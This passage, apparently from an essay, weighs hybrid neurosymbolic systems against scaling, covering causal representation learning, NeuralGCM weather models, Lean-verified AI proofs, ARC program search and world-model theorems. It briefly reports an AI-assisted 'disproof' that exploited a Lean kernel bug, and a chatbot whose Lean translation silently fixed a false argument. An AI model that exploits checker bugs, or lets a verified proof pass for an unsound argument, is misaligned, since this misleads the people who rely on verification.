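Causal discovery assumes that somebody has already chosen the variables. A camera records pixels but doesn't directly record their causes, such as the position of a lamp. Causal representation learning tries to recover these causes from raw observations.

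Without further assumptions, it is impossible. Suppose that two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, determine an image, and that both follow a bell curve with variance 1. Now define two mixtures:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve as z₁ and z₂. A network that turns u₁ and u₂ back into z₁ and z₂ before drawing the image will produce exactly the same images as one that starts from the true factors. If z₁ is a lamp's brightness and z₂ its height, the mixtures don't correspond to anything that someone could adjust separately, but nobody could tell from any number of images that they are wrong. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They also trained more than 12,000 networks and found no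 reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels.

Interventions can distinguish the true factors from the mixtures. Suppose an experimenter varies the brightness more widely, raising the variance of z₁ to 4, and leaves the height alone. This changes only one of the true factors, but it changes the variances of both mixtures and makes them correlated. Knowing that each experiment changes only one factor is therefore enough to reject the mixtures.

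*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proved that when the factors influence each other linearly and the observations are a linear mixture of them, one intervention on each factor is enough to recover the factors, and in the worst case fewer are not enough. For more general relationships, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) showed that two different interventions on each factor suffice if each one completely overrides the factor's usual causes. *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) showed that pairs of observations can also work, using images of the same scene before and after a change to an unknown factor. Even in the best case, these methods recover the factors without names and on an arbitrary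 scale, so a person still has to work out which one is, for example, brightness.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested this theory on a light tunnel, a physical device in which a camera photographs a light source through two polarising filters. A computer sets the colour of the light and the angles of the filters, so the true factors are known, and they built the experiment to satisfy the methods' main assumptions. Every method they tried failed to recover the factors. Most also failed when a simple simulation replaced the photographs, which suggests problems with the methods themselves and not only with messy real data. A hybrid that needs causal variables from images therefore still depends on people to name and label them.

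### Assumptions that the data cannot check

Critics can object that these methods only appear to get causal knowledge from data, because their reliability comes from a causal graph that the data cannot confirm. Stith and colleagues concede that the absence of hidden confounders is untestable in practice. Double machine learning may make the problem worse by putting a narrow confidence interval around a biased estimate, since the interval accounts for random error but not for a missing variable.

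Zapata Gonzalez replies that decisions rest on causal assumptions anyway, and that a graph at least makes them visible to others. A manager who cuts staff because staffing correlates with energy use has assumed that staffing affects energy use. If that assumption is drawn in a graph, an engineer can point out that batch size affects both. Some graphs also imply predictions that data can refute. If exercise affects blood pressure only through weight, the two should be unrelated among people of the same weight, and a clear correlation there would show that the graph is wrong.

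Analysts can also calculate how badly an assumption would have to fail to account for an estimated effect. In the example with the hidden variable W, the estimated effect was 1.0 and the residual treatment had a variance of 2. For confounding to account for the whole estimate, the effect of W on the treatment times its effect on the outcome would have to be 2, as it would be if W raised the treatment by one unit and the outcome by two. Someone who doubts the result then has to suggest a factor that strong, and others can look for it.

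This kind of argument helped settle whether smoking causes lung cancer. In the 1950s, some statisticians suggested that a hidden trait might cause both smoking and the disease. Cornfield and colleagues (1959) answered in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. A hidden trait could explain that difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

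The reply is strongest when the graph is small and people who know the subject have argued over each arrow. It is weaker for a graph discovered from data with hundreds of arrows, which nobody is likely to examine one by one. Researchers have begun to train causal foundation models that report how far an estimate could move under hidden confounding of a given strength. An analyst still has to use knowledge from outside the data to decide what strength is plausible.

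## Networks joined to simulators, search and proof checkers

A causal graph can fit the data and still be wrong. A third family of hybrid systems combines a network with an explicit component that people usually have more reason to trust, such as the equations of physics, a proof checker or an ordinary computer program. The network proposes all or part of an answer, and the other component constrains or checks it.

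Chiatti and colleagues, whose RAIL paper appeared in August 2026, compare such systems by asking four questions:

- **Reasoning:** How explicit are the steps from input to answer? They may be hidden in a network's connection strengths, written out in formal logic, or somewhere in between.
- **Assurances:** What does the design guarantee? DeepProbLog, for example, rules out answers that break its rules, while the semantic loss only discourages them.
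- **Interfacing:** What knowledge can people put in, and what can they read out?
- **Learning:** What does the system learn from data, and what did people write beforehand?

A system can do well on one of RAIL's questions and badly on another. Chiatti and colleagues call their treatment "only qualitative" and give no way to measure the answers, so RAIL can be used as a checklist but not to rank systems.

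### Weather models with equations inside

Weather forecasting is useful for comparing hybrids with pure networks because both forecast the same weather, and their forecasts can be checked within days. Traditional forecasts come from a simulator that divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air moves between them. Clouds are often smaller than a box, so scientists add simplified formulas for their effects. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the persistent error in simulated temperature and rainfall to such simplifications.

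Purely learned weather models do not use physical equations. Pangu-Weather, one of the models compared in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), was trained on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. It has separate networks for forecasting 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead and chains them together. A 31-hour forecast can use one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and one 1-hour step.

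NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google, keeps the equations for the large-scale movement of air and uses a network for what happens inside the boxes. At each step:

next state = current state + change from the equations + change from the network

As *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) explains, the network learns from the difference between the equations' output and the weather record. If the equations predict that a box will warm by 0.5 degrees over six hours, but the recorded rise is only 0.2, the network should learn to contribute −0.3 degrees in such conditions. The difference might arise because clouds form there and block the sun.

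Training uses forecasts of up to five days, so the network must also learn to keep its errors from building up over many steps. This requires calculating how a small change to one connection would alter the forecast days later. *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NeuralGCM's code calculates such effects automatically through both the equation solver and the network.

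The model is partly interpretable. A scientist can raise the temperature of the sea and run the model again, but can't see why the network cooled a particular grid box. The equations alone also don't guarantee that the total mass of the air stays constant. To keep the model stable, Chen and colleagues fixed the average surface pressure of the globe, which reflects that mass.

The hybrid model NeuralGCM has no decisive lead on ordinary forecasts. Chen and colleagues summarise earlier tests as showing that its forecasts are as good as or better than those of purely learned and physics-based models.

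The equations might matter more over many years, when small errors can accumulate. Chen and colleagues used NeuralGCM to simulate 1979 to 2014 three times, supplying observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The model simulated mid-latitude storms about as well as conventional climate models, although its storms covered too large an area. It also reproduced the pattern of El Niño's effects on distant weather, but exaggerated them. However, purely learned models can also simulate long periods. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* compares NeuralGCM's long-term trends with those of ACE2, which contains no equations of motion.

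A warmer world is a harder test because no network's training data includes one. Chen and colleagues raised the temperature of the whole sea surface by 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees. In most regions, sea surface temperature rarely varies by more than 2 degrees from year to year, so the 3- and 4-degree increases were well outside the network's training data. Average temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in physics-based models, but the upper atmosphere warmed differently. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of 2 degrees of warming that emphasised the role of NeuralGCM's equations in keeping its response realistic.

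These studies are the best evidence for the hybrid design in this field, but they have two weaknesses. Nobody has observed a world 4 degrees warmer, so the researchers could compare NeuralGCM only with other models, which have their own errors. The versions in these studies also take the sea temperature as given, and the one in the 2025 benchmark has no input for greenhouse gases. That version therefore can't predict the effect of more carbon dioxide unless somebody first works out how much the sea would warm.

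Extremes in today's climate are easier to check. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) tested NeuralGCM on the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, which came after its training period. Forecasts made two, four and six days ahead included the very high temperatures. One made ten days ahead followed the real weather until about day eight, then missed the heatwave.

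*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compared several models with the physics-based model of the European weather centre on extreme heat. GenCast, a purely learned model, was much better than the physics-based one. NeuralGCM, a hybrid, was better at most thresholds, but its advantage for record-breaking heat could have been due to chance. The researchers tested NeuralGCM at a different height and resolution, so the study doesn't rank it against GenCast. The GenCast result shows that a network without physics equations can forecast record heat well.

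One explanation is that weather that breaks a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's global training data. For example, a temperature that has never occurred in Seattle may be common in a desert. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) calls this "translocation" and notes that it works only when a good analogue exists elsewhere. Results also conflict. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites an earlier study that, according to its title, found that physics-based models outperform AI on record-breaking extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) used forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022 in a common test to find out why such studies disagree, but the test did not include a hybrid.

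Weather forecasts of a few days, then, give little support to premise 5, that larger networks and more data can't replace explicit structure. The case for keeping the equations is stronger for a changed climate, because the past contains fewer similar conditions.

### Proposals that a checker can reject

NeuralGCM's equations constrain a forecast but don't verify it, whereas a computer can verify a mathematical proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often write such proofs in Lean, where a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step.

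AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combines Lean with a network that searches for proofs:

1. A person or another program states the theorem in Lean.
2. The network proposes steps, such as a lemma, which is a smaller result to prove first.
3. Lean rejects each step that is invalid. For a valid one, it works out what remains to be proved.
4. The system explores the most promising branches until nothing remains.

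The network can propose proof steps freely because the proof checker rejects invalid ones, so a bad guess wastes only time. Successful steps can be used for further training, and new lemmas can help with later problems.

Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

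A wrong proof can't pass a correct checker, but checkers are programs and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed an older version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Its creator, Breitner (2026), writes in *Riemann con leche* of not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean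 unless somebody had asked it to.

A more ordinary danger is stating the theorem wrongly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on his Xena blog in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless Lean version uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake would make the theorem impossible to prove, but other mistakes could make a hard theorem trivially easy, and Lean would accept a proof of the easy version.

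Checking the statement can take a lot of work. AI has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills many volumes. To be sure that the Lean statement matches the theorem, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Among 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, he found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

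A correct formal proof also does not show that the written explanation beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

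They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five. The theorem is still proved, but readers have to check the written argument separately.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all of these zeros lie on a certain vertical line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

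Mathematicians knew within a day that the proof was correct. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the formal statement is right, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal version of the statement for Mathlib more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof.

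Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check, including those by six kernels. A shorter proof is not necessarily easier to follow, and the team also posted a "readable edition" about four times as long as the compact one.

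Understanding the proof has taken longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it last of three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them. A draft guide on Rubinstein's website is meant to explain the argument in the style of classical number theory. By November 22, it had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, although the formal proof has no such gaps.

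The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has therefore been verified, although people are still working out why it works. This is a much stronger counterexample to premise 3 than multiplying two numbers, because it shows that people can check an enormous chain of reasoning that no individual has read, though they have to trust the checkers. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Several independent checkers are an unusually good authority for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but they don't help someone who wants to adapt its ideas to another problem.

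Chiatti and colleagues see the same imbalance in AlphaProof. People can easily add knowledge, for example by supplying a lemma, and can inspect every line of the finished proof. But AlphaProof can't explain why it proposed a particular step, because that choice happens inside the network.

A language model can at least explain how it found a proof. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%. Anthropic published the proof with Claude's own account of how it found the result. The account may be useful to mathematicians, but Claude gave it after the fact, and Lean can't check whether it describes what happened in the network.

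This approach requires an exactly stated problem and a way to check whether an answer is right. Medical predictions can rarely be checked this way, so success in mathematics does little to resolve Rudin's worry about them.

### Searching for programs

The ARC puzzles lie between these cases, because part of an answer is easy to check. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules down in advance, and a few examples are far too few to train a network in the standard way.

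Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 system that solves some of these puzzles without a neural network. AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It uses evolutionary search, repeatedly altering programs and keeping the better ones, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It prefers programs that compress the examples, such as "paint the largest shape red", which is short and can be applied to other grids. A program that listed the colour of every square would reproduce the examples perfectly, but it would be long and useless on a new grid.

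A person can read the program that AlexNot finds, and a computer can check that it fits the examples, but neither guarantees that the program is correct. If the largest shape is also the leftmost one in every example, "paint the leftmost shape red" fits as well as "paint the largest shape red". AlexNot therefore keeps a range of candidate programs instead of only the best one.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle attempted. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They report that it did better than either part alone.

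According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. The test sets differ, so the exact gaps don't mean much, but a 64-point lead over the combined system is too large to dismiss. AlexNot shows that explicit search can solve some unfamiliar problems very cheaply and with readable reasoning, but not that a system needs hand-built structure to solve most of them. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not want the field to abandon networks.

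### Whether tool use makes a hybrid

GPT-6.2 Astra's score counts against premise 5 only if the model is not itself a hybrid, and researchers disagree about what counts as one. Today's language models can write a program, run it and use the result. Belle and Marcus count this as neurosymbolic, and so do Chiatti and colleagues, because the program has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on the network. Case and Danger suggest ways to make language models "convert themselves" into hybrids, which implies that they are not hybrids yet.

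Claude's August work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a language model may use explicit tools such as scripts, numerical checks and proof checkers. The staff member who started the project is not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. After 650 ideas had failed, about 60 copies of Claude spent a day and a half running 2,400 commands, writing hundreds of Python scripts and making thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Claude later helped write a formal proof for Lean to check.

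If this counts as a hybrid, it supports premise 4 but makes premise 5 almost impossible to test, because few leading systems would then count as pure networks. The hybrid position also loses most of its content, because people who expect large networks to learn what they need have no reason to object to a network using a computer.

Python does not qualify under the narrower definition, which requires structure that represents the problem itself, because Python contains no number theory. Claude chose the ideas and wrote the scripts, so any structure the work had came from a trained network. On this definition, this seriously weakens Premise 5 in mathematics, though Lean gave other people a reason to accept the result, which the network could not do alone.

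The label matters less than who wrote the explicit part and whether an answer can avoid it:

| System | Explicit part | Who wrote it | Can an answer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Equations for moving air | People | No, but the network adds to the result |
| AlphaProof | Lean's rules of logic | People | No |
| AlexNot | A program for each puzzle | The search, from parts that people wrote | No |
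| Language model with Python | A program for each task | The language model | Yes |

The last row offers the weakest guarantee. Chiatti and colleagues note that reliability depends on which tool the model chooses and how it uses the result, and that both are often brittle. An early mistake can also spread through later steps. Suppose someone gives a language model the earlier hospital table and asks whether the treatment works. If the model writes a program that compares overall recovery rates and ignores severity, Python will do the arithmetic correctly and report no error, even though the comparison makes a helpful treatment look harmful.

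## Whether large networks learn causal structure on their own

Premise 5 denies that a large network can learn from its data the structure that hybrid systems have built in. If it can, hybrid systems are unnecessary. The best-known argument against premise 5 is historical and comes from Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but progress stalled, and general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. In the 1970s, for example, statistical speech recognisers beat rivals that contained hand-written knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering structure rather than the structure they have already discovered.

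Supporters of scaling can accept that causal structure matters, since they claim only that a network will learn it when its training tasks require it. Recent results fit Sutton's pattern, including the success of pretrained networks on tables and GPT-6.2 Astra's large lead over hand-built search on the ARC puzzles. But more computation does not always supply the information a network needs. A chess or Go program can play any number of games and record the result of every move, while a hospital can't try every treatment on every patient.

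### What robust decisions require

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that any decision-making system that copes well with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its design or training. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

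The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The decision affects the payoff only directly, without changing anything else that the payoff depends on. Classifying a scan qualifies, but steering a car does not.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.
- The agent's regret, meaning the gap between its average payoff and the best achievable one, is at most δ after every intervention in a very large set. This set includes changes to any variable in the environment, even those the agent never observes, and random mixtures of such changes.
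- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unannounced changes is at least as hard.

As with the causal hierarchy theorem, there are exceptions, but they have measure zero.

The proof shows how an outsider could work out the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Suppose an agent can't see lamps X and Y, and wins $1 if it correctly bets whether Y is on. The outsider wants to know p, the probability that Y is on after somebody switches X on by hand.

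1. The outsider tells the agent that somebody has switched on lamp X. The agent bets "on".
2. The outsider tells it that somebody has switched lamp X on and lamp Y off. The agent bets "off".
3. The outsider then describes a lottery that picks the first situation with probability q and the second otherwise. Lamp Y is now on with probability qp, so the best bet changes from "off" to "on" when qp passes 0.5.
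4. The outsider varies q and watches for the change. If it comes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

The outsider repeats this with lamp X switched off by hand. If the probability that lamp Y is on drops from 0.8 to 0.3, lamp X affects lamp Y, and if it stays at 0.8, lamp X does not. The full proof uses this method to recover a whole causal graph, starting with the variables that directly affect the payoff and working back to their causes.

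The outsider can recover only a less exact model from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret can be up to 5 cents, it might change its bet anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, so the outsider's estimate of p could range from 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt proved that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that very weak causal links may go undetected. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for good decisions after any of these interventions.

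The theorem does not imply that training will produce such an agent. In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to predict a label from features and must then handle changes to either. To do this, it must learn whether the label causes the features or the reverse, and data from a single environment generally aren't enough to tell. If the training data don't determine the causal direction, no training method can make the system robust to all these changes.

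### Agents that can reach many goals

A second theorem covers agents that do change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that receives goals made up of several steps, such as a maintenance robot that must either complete a repair or find an engineer. They use "world model" for a table of probabilities P, each giving the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. They proved that anyone can reconstruct this table from the agent's choices, with an error of at most:

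√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is now the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that falls at most 10% short, the error is at most 0.11 with goals of 50 steps and 0.03 with goals of 500. An agent that falls up to 90% short has the same limit of 0.03 if it can handle goals of about 4,500 steps.

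The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches its choice. For instance, an outsider could ask a robot to choose between two goals for its next 50 attempts to open a stiff door, either succeeding more than k times or succeeding at most k times. If the robot switches from the first goal to the second when k reaches about 30, the door must open on roughly 60% of attempts.

Richens and colleagues proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception, since such an agent can behave perfectly and still reveal nothing about these probabilities. For longer goals, their result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no model because the world is its own best model.

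They also tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The reconstructed tables were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) has since proved a version that requires only good average performance and allows agents to randomize their choices. Answering counterfactual questions still requires further assumptions.

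The 2025 theorem requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. A table of what follows each action does not generally show which of two variables affects the other at the same moment. An agent can therefore pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing the direction of every causal arrow, but it needs the directions to cope with arbitrary changes to the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan in 2025 extended the 2024 result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. The 2026 paper itself considers agents that are not told which task they face and must keep any knowledge of the environment in memory.

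### Why both sides cite these theorems

Both advocates of hybrids and supporters of scaling can cite the theorems, which show that an agent of any design needs a causal model to be robust. Advocates of hybrids can argue that it therefore seems sensible to aim for one directly, and Richens and Everitt say that their result justifies research on learning causal variables from raw data. Supporters of scaling can argue that a network that becomes robust through ordinary training has learned the causal model without anyone writing it in.

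Both readings are correct, but neither settles premise 5. The theorems assume an agent that is already robust, and nobody has shown that today's large networks are robust to anything like the full set of interventions. Good performance after ordinary changes is much weaker evidence. In Nastl and Hardt's sixteen tasks, the models that used every feature, causal or not, did best in new domains.

The theorems help less with premise 3 than they seem to. Richens and Everitt write that from a sufficiently capable and robust controller "we can always extract an interpretable causal model". In principle, this would let people use an opaque network and still obtain a readable account of the domain it deals with. But in the proof, whoever extracts the model must know the payoffs and the list of variables, and must query the agent about a great many hypothetical interventions. Richens and Everitt leave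 efficient methods to future work. The procedure also recovers facts about the environment, not about the agent's reasoning. As Richens and colleagues point out, the agent's choices may encode a world model that it never uses for planning.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ordinary training produces such models, using a subject where the right answer is known. Kepler could predict where planets would be by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides. The experiments examined whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

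Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the orbits in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little more to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the data points from our solar system. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already computed forces to predict orbits should have learned this task easily.

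In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression to find the formula that best fit the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

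Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks almost always predicted legal moves, but after further training on small artificial tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to list the legal moves.

Some of the evidence from Othello better supports the idea that networks learn structure. In another of Vafa and colleagues' tests, networks had to identify which player had more pieces on the board. A network that had first been trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not, so the earlier training had taught it a lot about the board. Richens and Everitt describe earlier work in which researchers found a representation of the board inside an Othello network and changed it.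 The network then predicted moves that fit the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in its training games.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they seem to have failed to recognise when it applied. The trial covered only five solar systems, and these models are now far behind the best ones.

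### How much structure the network needed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to a mundane cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an arbitrary code for each bin, so at the start of training it had no way to tell that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. The network learned only an imprecise map of space, and without accurate distances it could not work out forces that depend on distance.

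Liu and colleagues gave a similar network ordinary numerical coordinates. They also added random noise to the positions it saw in training, so that it would learn to correct small errors instead of letting them build up. It now predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had. To find out what the network represented, they checked how well a simple weighted sum of its internal activations could reproduce various quantities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

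| Positions the network could see | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With only two positions, the network can't fit an ellipse to the orbit, so it has to compute how the planet's velocity is changing, which depends on the force. The match shows that the network contains this information, but it does not output an explicit law, and researchers have to know what to look for.

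This reply partly supports both sides. None of the three changes gave the network any information about gravity, so the structure it needed was far weaker than a causal graph or a set of equations. But somebody had to choose the two-position limit, and training on more data would not have produced it. The version that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise, so standard training, which rewards accuracy, would favour that version.

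Learning Newton's laws also gave the networks no advantage on the training data, because every simulated planet moved in an ellipse around its sun, undisturbed by other planets. The two approaches give different answers only when something disturbs the orbit, such as a passing star or a rocket firing its engine. By the 2024 theorem, an agent that had to cope with many such interventions would need to learn the forces, but a network can continue undisturbed orbits without them.

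In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn says that a system understands something, to a degree, if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable prediction. He thinks deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of many pieces that each work locally instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. He leaves language models for separate treatment.

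### Swinging lamps and altered gravity

More recent experiments have used data in which something outside the system disturbs it. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) further trained six image-to-video networks on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The networks also received the ceiling's motion as input. The training objective measured only how well they matched the clips and included no laws of physics.

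The researchers tested three effects, each harder to learn than the one before:

- A lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm. All six networks reproduced this.
- A lamp on a rigid rod moves along an arc, so it rises at each end of its swing. Five networks reproduced this accurately.
- Wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones, by 7.1% when the starting angle is 60 degrees instead of 10. The same five networks reproduced this, although the effect accounts for under 1% of the motion in the training clips.

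They also tested intervention by halving the earthquake, stopping it or switching to another one halfway through a clip. Five of the six networks did well, accurately following between 53 and 63 of the 63 changes, while the sixth followed 27.

A single score can mislead, as one failure shows. Researchers released a lamp from rest at 60 degrees and gave a network called Hunyuan only the first frame. In the video it generated, the lamp stayed motionless. When they instead gave it two seconds of real swinging that ended in the same position, it continued the swing with the right timing. Hunyuan had learned how a lamp swings but did not infer from a still picture that this one should start. Only one of the six networks started the swing from a single frame, and only in three of four runs.

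These results are the best evidence here that a large network can learn a physical law that nobody built in, but they do not show that scale alone is enough. Before the extra training, none of the six networks produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, although they had been trained on large collections of video. The extra clips also worked somewhat like experiments, because the shaking came from outside and the networks' input showed exactly what it was. Gravity was the same in every clip, so nothing tested whether the networks could handle a change in the law itself.

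Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, tested such changes in three simulated systems: charged particles in a ring, charged particles on a grid, and shallow water. Their networks were tiny, with about 9,000 connection strengths, and contained some general physics. For example, a channel for friction could remove energy but never add it. For a quantity θ that the researchers planned to change, such as gravity or electric charge, they also supplied the form of its influence:

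rule of motion = θ × g(state) + h(state)

The network learned the functions g and h from data. It could then calculate what would happen at an unseen value of θ by putting that value into the formula. Networks of the same size without the built-in structure did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. The structured networks also failed when the researchers changed something for which they had supplied no formula, with errors between seven and a billion times as large as on familiar cases.

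Wang and colleagues explain why the plain networks failed with an argument much like the one about the two lamps. Many functions agree at every value of θ in the training data but disagree elsewhere, so more data of the same kind can't determine which is right. This strongly supports premise 5 in cases where nobody has recorded anything like the new condition. However, the formula they supplied contained the crucial part of the answer, and the experiments compared small networks with each other. A large network trained on many different systems might have learned that gravity usually enters this way.

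### From causal parrots to new stories

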